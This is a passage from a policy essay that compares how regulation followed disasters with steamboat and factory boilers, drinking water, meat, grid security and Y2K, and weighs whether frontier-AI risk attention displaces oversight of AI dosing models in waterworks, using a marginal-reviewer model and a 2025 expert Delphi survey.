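Steam boilers also powered factories, but Congress did not regulate them there. Ten weeks after the second steamboat act, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* complained that New York had hundreds of high-pressure boilers in its cellars. One had exploded two years earlier, killing many people, and the city had done nothing to prevent another explosion. The magazine's prediction that nobody would enforce the steamboat law was too pessimistic.

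In July 1867 a boiler exploded at a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and killed six people, including an 11-year-old boy on his first day at work. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* reconstructs the inquest. The boiler was 17 months old, and its maker had already patched it three times. The engineer, who died, had told the mill girls where to run if anything happened. After two weeks of contradictory testimony, the jury blamed nobody and declared the cause unknown, although a court later found the owners liable.

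By 1869, most states seem to have had some law on supervising boilers, but Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* judged the supervision so poor "as almost to amount to nothing". So factories were still waiting for an effective law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent its own inspectors to customers' boilers and published what they found. Its records for 1880, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881, list 170 explosions that killed 259 people. Woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, while steamboats, tugs, dredges and dry docks together had 15.

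These numbers alone don't show that Congress had regulated the wrong boilers, because they don't account for how many boilers were in each use. In 1869 the magazine had estimated that there were "hundreds of boilers on land to one on water". Even at 100 to one, the boilers on water would have exploded about ten times as often per boiler as the rest. Congress may therefore have started with the more dangerous use as well as the more visible one, even though most deaths now happened elsewhere.

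Congress also had clearer authority over boats. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court had confirmed its power to regulate commerce on navigable waters, whereas factories were a matter for the states. Steamboat accidents killed dozens of passengers at a time, while factory explosions killed an average of one or two workers, and owners could often defeat a claim by arguing that the worker had been careless. By 1897 the United States averaged one boiler explosion a day. In Birkland's terms, factory explosions were too frequent and too scattered to make good focusing events.

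A high death toll did not guarantee close scrutiny. In April 1865, three boilers exploded on the steamship *Sultana* near Memphis, killing more than 1,500 people. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the country was preoccupied with recovering from the Civil War and had little interest in a full investigation.

A boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905 changed factory law. It killed 58 people and injured 117. The roof and all four floors collapsed, trapping survivors under timber and machinery, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018), which attributes the explosion to an overworked boiler. But a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler told the investigation that there had been no carelessness and that the defect was "impossible to discover", according to J.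 F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The company inspected boilers, so it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If the conclusion was correct, however, better inspections would not have saved the factory, and the remedy had to include rules for designing and building boilers.

Massachusetts passed such a law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference". ASME then wrote a model code for other states and published it in 1915. Some boilermakers and railway managers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states have now adopted parts of the code by law, and the code's safety record is "outstanding". But ASME is judging its own work, and steel and welding also improved over the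 same decades. Nobody has separated the code's effect from the effect of those improvements in the way Langlois and colleagues tried to for steamboats.

As with AI, lawmakers dealt first with the use the public saw. For half a century, people in ordinary workplaces went on dying from the same technology. The federal government also lacked clear authority over factories, much as the EPA lacks clear authority over the security of waterworks today.

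But boilers differ from AI in water treatment in important ways. Everyone in a town hears a boiler explode, and by 1880 an insurer was counting explosions nationally, but nobody counts bad coagulant doses. Deaths from boilers in mills were already known, and AI in water treatment has no comparable toll. Boats and mills also used much the same boiler, so inspectors could apply what they learned on boats to mills, whereas tests of frontier models reveal little about dosing models.

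### Drinking water after Milwaukee

In 1993, the parasite *Cryptosporidium* made some 400,000 people ill in Milwaukee. It resists chlorine, so a waterworks has to remove it mainly by settling and filtering. American officials already knew it could cause large outbreaks, because in 1987 it had made an estimated 13,000 people ill in Carrollton, Georgia, although the town filtered its water and met the standards of the time. The EPA issued stricter rules for surface water in 1989, but designed them around other organisms.

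The Milwaukee plant had recently changed its coagulant, and its staff struggled to find the right dose as the lake water worsened. They measured the turbidity of the treated water only once every eight hours. It peaked at about 1.7 units, which was unusually high for the plant but within the rules at the time. This closely resembles the failure imagined earlier for Hwaseong, except that people chose the doses. A wrong coagulant dose is clearly a serious hazard, but the Milwaukee case also suggests that a good model with frequent measurements could be safer than the manual dosing it replaces.

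The Milwaukee outbreak sped up the EPA's negotiations over new treatment rules, which were already under way. Congress told the agency in 1996 to address the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, and the agency issued the rule in December 1998. It required larger plants that filter river or lake water to remove 99% of the parasite and lowered the turbidity limits to the current 0.3 and 1. Larger plants had until January 2002 to comply, almost nine years after the outbreak, and smaller ones had until 2005.

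No American outbreak from tap water has since come close to Milwaukee's in size. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because there had been no outbreak of that size in the decades before 1993 either. The rule did make readings like Milwaukee's a violation, and a plant's operators must now respond to them before anyone proves that people are ill.

### Meat after Jack in the Box

In the winter of 1992–93, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 700 people in four western states with a dangerous strain of bacteria, *E. coli* O157:H7. Four children died. Scientists had linked the strain to fast-food hamburgers in 1982, after two outbreaks in Oregon and Michigan. In 1985 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised the government to base meat inspection on the control of microbes. But federal inspectors still checked carcasses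 mainly by sight, touch and smell, none of which can detect *E. coli*.

In 1994 the Department of Agriculture used its existing power to declare ground beef containing the strain adulterated, which made it illegal to sell. Industry groups sued and lost. In July 1996 the department required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP, the system of hazard controls described earlier, and to test for bacteria. Large plants had to comply by January 1998 and the smallest by January 2000.

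Reported infections with the strain fell by about 40% between the late 1990s and 2004 in the areas that federal health officials monitored. The rule probably helped, but restaurants were also cooking hamburgers more thoroughly, and large buyers had begun to demand tests of their own. A federal appeals court limited the rule in 2001, when it stopped the department from closing a plant solely because its beef had failed salmonella tests.

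The outbreak had nearly every feature of a strong focusing event. Health officials quickly traced it to a familiar company and food, the victims were children, and experts had recommended a remedy eight years earlier. If a camera inspecting poultry carcasses missed contaminated birds, evidence of the failure would be much harder to gather, because salmonella has many sources and people often recover without a laboratory test.

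### Control systems in electricity and water

In 1997 a presidential commission warned that attackers could reach the computers that control power and water. Electricity got binding security standards about a decade later, but water still has no comparable standards.

The blackout that triggered mandatory reliability standards for electricity involved a failure of ordinary automation, not hacking. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and the local utility's operators did not realise how serious the situation was because their alarm software had stopped working without their noticing. Until then, the industry had written its own reliability standards and could not force anyone to follow them. Proposals to make them mandatory had been before Congress since the late 1990s.

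In 2005, Congress gave federal regulators the power to make grid reliability standards mandatory, and it defined reliability broadly enough to include cybersecurity. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, and regulators approved the main set of security standards in January 2008. A blackout caused by trees and a software bug had helped to produce cybersecurity rules, because people who wanted those rules could attach them to a bill that was already moving through Congress. Similarly, an outage that didn't involve AI might lead to rules on AI in control rooms if somebody had drafted them in advance.

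It is hard to say how many attacks the power grid's security standards have prevented. They cover the high-voltage network but not most local distribution. Disasters also don't always lead to binding rules, even where regulators have the authority to impose them. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against freezing, but this remained largely voluntary. In February 2021 a longer freeze cut power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Texas then made winter protection mandatory.

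The EPA tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems without a new law by interpreting its existing inspection rules to cover it. A federal appeals court suspended this policy in July 2023, and the agency withdrew it in October. The next month, hackers took control of equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The incident made national news but did not lead to a mandate. In 2024, members of the House proposed creating an organisation like the one for electricity to write security standards for water. The American Water Works Association, which had joined the court challenge, supported that approach, so the industry's objection was partly to who would write the rules. The bill did not pass in that Congress.

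A much larger wave of attacks followed in the summer of 2026. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article from October, reports that it affected 12 states. The EPA could require risk assessments and emergency plans, and could order a utility to fix a critical weakness in an emergency, but it still lacked clear authority to impose broad security requirements. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill that would set tiered security standards and provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. The administration has begun a pilot programme in Texas in which security companies look for weaknesses in utilities' systems for free. Hackers were still targeting water utilities at the end of November.

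Differences between the two industries help explain the gap. Power companies share a network, so one careless utility can black out its neighbours, which gives the careful ones a reason to want rules for everybody. Water systems are mostly separate and small, with little money for security. The blackout also stopped New York City, whereas the attacks of 2026 caused flooding and lost pressure in scattered towns, apparently without making the water unsafe. It is too early to conclude that those attacks changed nothing, because Birkland usually looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which here means until the summer of 2028.

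Even if the senators' bill passes, its main purpose will be to keep intruders out, not to check a dosing model's decisions.

### The year 2000 fault

Before 2000, governments and companies examined a vast amount of mundane software that had not yet caused a disaster. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. A bank could miscalculate interest, and a control system that scheduled maintenance by date could shut equipment down. A few programmers had pointed this out in the 1970s, and the warnings became widespread after 1993. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the problem, and estimates for the whole world were several times higher.

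Very little of this depended on a new safety law. American securities regulators told companies to disclose whether they were ready, bank examiners checked the banks, and the electricity industry held national drills in 1999. Congress passed two laws, mainly to encourage companies to share information and to limit lawsuits.

Managers could not keep postponing Y2K repairs, as they can a check on a dosing model, because the work had to be done by 1 January 2000. The date was in effect a focusing event that everyone could see coming. It gave journalists a story with a deadline, so accounting programs and pump controllers became front-page news for a while.

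Engineers also knew what fault to look for. They could search a program for two-digit years or set a test computer's clock forward. There is no comparable test for how a dosing model will respond to an algal bloom unlike any in its data. Replaying records of past storms through the model is useful, but the utility still cannot show that it has found every weakness.

Companies also faced liability, because after so many public warnings they could hardly tell a court that the failure had been unforeseeable. Auditors asked about this kind of failure, insurers began to exclude it from their policies, and large customers demanded written assurances from suppliers. A water company whose model misjudged a storm would have a better excuse, since no court has yet had to decide what checks on such a model are reasonable.

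Almost nothing serious went wrong on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. Sceptics, among them the Australian economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. They argue that it would have been cheaper, and enough, to check the critical systems and fix the rest as they failed. Defenders reply that engineers found and fixed many real faults during testing. They add that countries that started late relied less on computers and bought much of their software from suppliers who had already repaired it for American customers. Both sides may be partly right, since the repairs to power and banking systems could have been worth the cost even if many office computers needed no attention.

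When nothing fails after repairs, it is hard to tell whether the repairs worked or were never needed. Anyone who pays to prevent a failure in an AI-controlled waterworks will face the same difficulty, and may find it harder to get funding for the next round of checks.

Some of the faults that engineers missed in their costly software checks for the year 2000 produced errors that were hard to notice. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages from January 2000 and so underestimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The results looked plausible, as a slightly wrong chemical dose would, and more than 150 women received them before staff discovered the error in May.

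### What the cases share

For each hazard, the table shows the time from an early warning to the disaster, and from the disaster to the rule. Most of these hazards had several early warnings, so choosing one is a judgement.

| Case | Early warning | Disaster | Binding rule | Wait before disaster | Wait after disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger steamboats | 1817 | 1838 | 1838, strengthened in 1852 | 21 years | Months, then 14 years |
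| Factory boilers | 1850 | 1905 | 1907, in Massachusetts | 55 years | 2 years |
| *Cryptosporidium* in water | 1987 | 1993 | 1998 | 6 years | Almost 6 years |
| *E. coli* in meat | 1982 | 1993 | 1996 | 11 years | 3 years |
| Security of electricity controls | 1997 | 2003 | 2008 | 6 years | Over 4 years |
| Security of water controls | 1997 | Unclear | None yet | – | – |
| Year 2000 fault | 1970s | None | Mostly existing rules | – | – |

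In most of these cases, experts had understood the danger and proposed at least part of the remedy years before the disaster, so more warnings alone might have achieved little. After the disaster, opponents could no longer block a proposal, or an agency gained the confidence to use its powers. The meat inspectors had such powers and acted fairly quickly, while the EPA lost time on cybersecurity because its authority was uncertain. People who want rules for AI in infrastructure could use the years before a disaster to settle which agency has the authority and to draft a test that an inspector could apply. The steamboat law of 1838 shows the risk of creating inspectors without telling them what to test.

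However, these histories cannot show how often regulation waits for a disaster. They are famous partly because a rule closely followed a disaster. General histories tend to leave out hazards that regulators controlled before any disaster happened, and they soon drop disasters that changed nothing, like the one at Carrollton. Even if the five subjects had been picked at random and regulation had waited for a disaster in four of them, that result would be compatible with a true rate as low as about one in three. Because the subjects were not picked at random, the uncertainty is even greater.

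Researchers can also easily credit a law to the wrong event. A steamboat exploded on the western rivers about every four weeks between 1845 and 1852, so almost any law passed in those years would have closely followed an explosion. To test properly whether regulation waits for disasters, researchers would have to list hazards before looking at their outcomes, then record which ones led to disasters and which ones were regulated.

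Some infrastructure rules came before any disaster. The United States licensed commercial nuclear reactors from the 1950s, before any of them had had a serious accident. The EU put AI safety components in water and electricity supply on its high-risk list in 2024, although no such component was known to have caused a disaster. If the duties that follow from that listing take effect in December 2027 as planned, and no such disaster happens first, infrastructure AI in Europe will be another counterexample to the claim that regulation waits for disasters.

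## Whether attention is scarce, and where more of it would prevent most harm

It takes staff, money and lawmakers' time to supervise infrastructure AI before a disaster happens, and some critics suspect that fear of human extinction has taken up too much of all three. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the doomsday risk had recently come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

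Whether or not the editorial is right about distraction, the next available reviewer might prevent more harm at a frontier laboratory than at a waterworks, or the reverse. The best place to send that person depends on what they could fix there, not on whether frontier AI has taken attention from infrastructure in the past.

### What warnings of extinction did to readers' other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online survey experiments with 10,800 different people. The experiments ran in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

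Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

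The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A dash means that the study did not use that measure.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

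Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were clearly significant. The headlines made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about what AI could do today.

May's drop of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger June study did not replicate it. The June p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop remains possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

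This is good evidence about individual opinion but weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can give two dangers high scores without choosing between them, whereas an editor with one free reporter has to choose. The participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

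The present harms in the study, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were also familiar. People already worried about them, so their concern could have fallen. Few people worry about a model that doses coagulant at a waterworks, so there is little concern for headlines to displace. A closer test would show people the same headlines and then ask them to divide ten reporters or inspectors among several subjects, including a waterworks.

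### Money, staff and time on the agenda

Officials' choices may matter more here than public opinion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper cites research suggesting that institutions and elites largely determine policy on issues the public gives low priority. An agency could therefore neglect waterworks without any change in public opinion.

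Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists warned of the danger in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. If another AI story draws public attention away from waterworks, it is probably one about chatbots and children. The paper aims to find messages that will mobilise people for regulation, so it is advocacy as well as research, but this finding is inconvenient for the many campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction.

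No study seems to have tracked whether grants, staff or hearings moved from infrastructure to frontier AI. Budgets give some sense of scale. In 2024 Congress allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology up to $10 million for its new AI safety institute, while the federal meat and poultry inspection service had a budget of more than $1 billion, which pays for inspecting carcasses rather than software. The two are funded from separate parts of the federal budget, so cutting the AI institute would not have paid for more meat and poultry inspectors.

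Two policies suggest that attention to frontier AI and to infrastructure can grow together. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, listed AI safety components in water and electricity supply. Lawmakers kept that entry when they later added duties for general-purpose models. The Biden order behind the infrastructure assessments also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and both requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online essay, argues that attention to different AI concerns usually grows together.

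Two cases can't establish a pattern, and even a law that covers both subjects can involve an unseen trade-off between them. European negotiators spent a night arguing about general-purpose models when they could have been defining "safety component", the term that now makes Hwaseong's dosing model so hard to classify. Other pressures may limit attention more than competition between the two subjects does. The American cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, mainly because of the administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

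Even if funding had clearly shifted, we would still need to know why. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques the distraction argument premise by premise. One version says that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. Industry funding of research may be another cause. A 2023 essay in Scientific American complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. Such sponsors may have little interest in mundane infrastructure uses such as coagulant dosing in water treatment.

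Comparing funders could help separate these causes. Suppose one foundation took up frontier risk in 2023, and its yearly grants for industrial AI safety then fell from ten to six. A similar foundation ignored frontier risk, and its grants fell from ten to nine. The difference between the two declines, three grants a year, would be the best estimate of what frontier risk displaced.

### What one more reviewer adds

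The size of a danger does not settle where the next person should work. What matters is the difference that person would make:

gain = expected yearly loss × share of the loss that one more reviewer removes

Suppose frontier AI is expected to cause 1,000 units of harm a year, and one more reviewer would reduce that by 0.01%, or 0.1 units. Suppose infrastructure AI is expected to cause only 50 units a year, but one more reviewer would reduce that by 0.5%, or 0.25 units, because few people have looked for faults and the easy ones to find are still there. With these invented figures, the infrastructure reviewer prevents two and a half times as much harm, even though frontier AI is expected to cause 20 times as much.

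Modest changes reverse the order.

| Change to the example | Frontier gain | Infrastructure gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Frontier loss is 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Frontier reviewer removes 0.03% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Infrastructure reviewer removes 0.15% | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Frontier loss is 2,000 and infrastructure reviewer removes 0.3% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Changing any of these inputs by a factor of 2.5 is enough to change the answer, and nobody knows any of them that precisely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters'. Using one group's estimate instead of the other's could change the answer even if every other number in the example stayed the same.

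The answer also depends on how many reviewers are available. Suppose each extra infrastructure reviewer achieves 10% less than the one before, while each extra frontier reviewer still adds 0.1. The ninth infrastructure reviewer would add 0.108 and the tenth 0.097, so the best split of 20 new reviewers would be nine in infrastructure and 11 at the frontier. A person can therefore believe that infrastructure is badly neglected and still want most of the new reviewers to work on frontier models.

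The comparison also depends on pay. If a frontier specialist cost four times as much as a water inspector, the inspector would prevent ten times as much harm per dollar, on the original figures.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank the dangers of AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

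They did this twice. In one scenario, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
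| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Infrastructure failure was not one of the 24 risks ranked. The closest is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI that performs unreliably. Failures in transport and power systems are classified under that category in an entry from the catalogue behind the 24 categories, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Damage to critical infrastructure*. Unreliable AI was not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. An attack on a waterworks would instead come under weapons and cyberattacks, which is near the top of both lists.

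The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%, and unreliable AI was not among them, so its figure must be between 5% and 10%, compared with 12% for dangerous capabilities. That gap is much smaller than the factor of 20 in the invented example.

This ratio shouldn't be used directly in the formula. The category includes every kind of unreliable AI, from hospital software to fraud detection, and infrastructure is an unknown share of it. The experts also counted a $100 billion loss and human extinction as the same level of harm, so two risks with similar chances of catastrophe could have very different expected losses.

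The study's industry ratings are also hard to use, because Saeri and colleagues grouped utilities with shops, transport and warehousing, and farming with mining, construction and manufacturing. Experts rated the farming group's vulnerability as fairly low, which Saeri and colleagues link to the group's limited use of AI. The experts judged "AI infrastructure providers" the least vulnerable of all the organisations and people they rated, but these are companies that supply computing power and data, not water.

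Low use keeps the expected loss down for now. RAND's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* places AI in the energy sector at lower levels of capability, but adds that some applications are starting to explore sustained autonomous operation. The expected loss will grow with use, and shared suppliers could make each failure harder to contain.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much any particular measure would help, but the difference between their two scenarios offers a hint. Precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points, one of the largest drops in the study. This could mean that frontier risks are easier to reduce, or only that a higher starting probability has further to fall, and the study doesn't show which. The drop also reflects a whole programme of precautions, while the formula needs the effect of adding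 one more person.

One expert on the panel thought catastrophe possible if fragile AI supports critical national infrastructure "without fallback mechanisms", but expected stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight to reduce the risk considerably. This is only one person's opinion, but if it is right, infrastructure may be a smaller problem that is easier to fix.

The panel has its own biases. Its members specialise in AI risk and some volunteered, so they may be more worried than other experts. They may also give more weight to conspicuous risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all members chose their top concerns, but 20th when those with relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise partly because some risks outside people's own fields are prominent.

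The panel's expertise was more balanced than you would expect from the complaint about frontier AI. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed knowledge of unreliable AI and 120 of dangerous capabilities, and many presumably claimed both. So there are plenty of specialists in how AI fails, but the survey did not ask whether any of them had worked in a treatment plant.

### Who could do the work

Scrutiny of frontier models can take reviewers away from infrastructure only if the same people could do both jobs. Some methods transfer between the two fields. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review techniques that engineers have long used in hazardous industries and show how to adapt them to advanced AI. One is the fault tree, which starts with an accident and works back through everything that must go wrong first.

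In a simple fault tree for a waterworks, cloudy water enters the mains only if the model underdoses in a storm, the operators miss the rising turbidity, and the filters let the particles through. If these failures are independent and their chances are 1 in 50, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, all three would happen together in 1 storm in 10,000.

An analyst can draw a similar tree for a frontier model that helps someone make a weapon. The user has to get past the model's safeguards, the help has to be correct, and the developer's monitoring has to miss it. But the probabilities are harder to estimate, because engineers have years of records on filters and meters and almost none on these steps. Unlike a storm, an attacker will also keep trying until the safeguards fail.

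Subject knowledge transfers less well. A biological weapons specialist who tests chatbots would be of little use at Hwaseong, and a water chemist could not judge whether a language model was deceiving its developer. The competition is mainly for machine-learning engineers, who could test either kind of model for errors in unfamiliar conditions.

Much of the infrastructure work does not need such engineers. American state inspectors, who visit every three years, could also ask whether a model sets the dose, when the supplier last changed the model, how often operators overrule it, and when staff last set a dose by hand. They could ask these questions, and request the weekly turbidity averages that reveal a slow drift, without knowing how a random forest works.

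The extra questions could take little staff time. Suppose 5,000 American plants used dosing models and the questions added two hours to each visit. Inspectors would visit about 1,670 of these plants a year, which adds roughly 3,300 hours, or the work of two full-time employees. A one-day course for 1,000 inspectors would take about five person-years, but only once. The numbers of plants and inspectors are invented. Even five times as much work would hardly affect the supply of frontier specialists.

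These visits would find a plant with no fallback, but probably not a flaw hidden in the software. A supplier might also change its model many times in three years. To catch hidden flaws and keep up with model changes, regulators would need a small central team to examine the suppliers, and that team would compete with frontier laboratories for staff. Inspectors are already busy, and states have gone to court over an earlier addition to their checks.

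### Measurements that could change minds

If plants with dosing models have no more alarms than similar plants without them, and their staff still dose well by hand, people who think the neglect is dangerous should lower their estimate of the expected loss. They should also stop blaming frontier AI for the neglect if the comparison of foundations shows no displaced grants, though the neglect might be just as serious.

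Those who trust the existing rules could test inspectors. A regulator could take real plant records, add signs of slow drift to some of them, and see how many inspectors noticed. If 18 out of 20 did, the sector rules would look adequate for that fault. If only three did, clean inspection reports would be weak evidence that the models had not drifted.

People who would put frontier models first most need to know what recent reviewers have achieved. Developers could publish how many serious problems outside reviewers found, how many of these their own staff had missed, and how many they fixed before release. There is a strong case for hiring an eleventh reviewer for a model if the tenth still finds serious problems, but if the tenth rarely finds anything the first nine missed, the eleventh might do more good elsewhere, even if the danger is enormous.

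According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the Delphi team plans to examine whether organisations' responses are in proportion to the experts' concern, which could expose large mismatches. But spending in proportion to concern is not necessarily the best use of money, because a very worrying risk may be harder to reduce than a lesser one. To be useful for waterworks, the next survey would also need to list infrastructure failure as a separate risk and include a question about what one more inspector could do about it.
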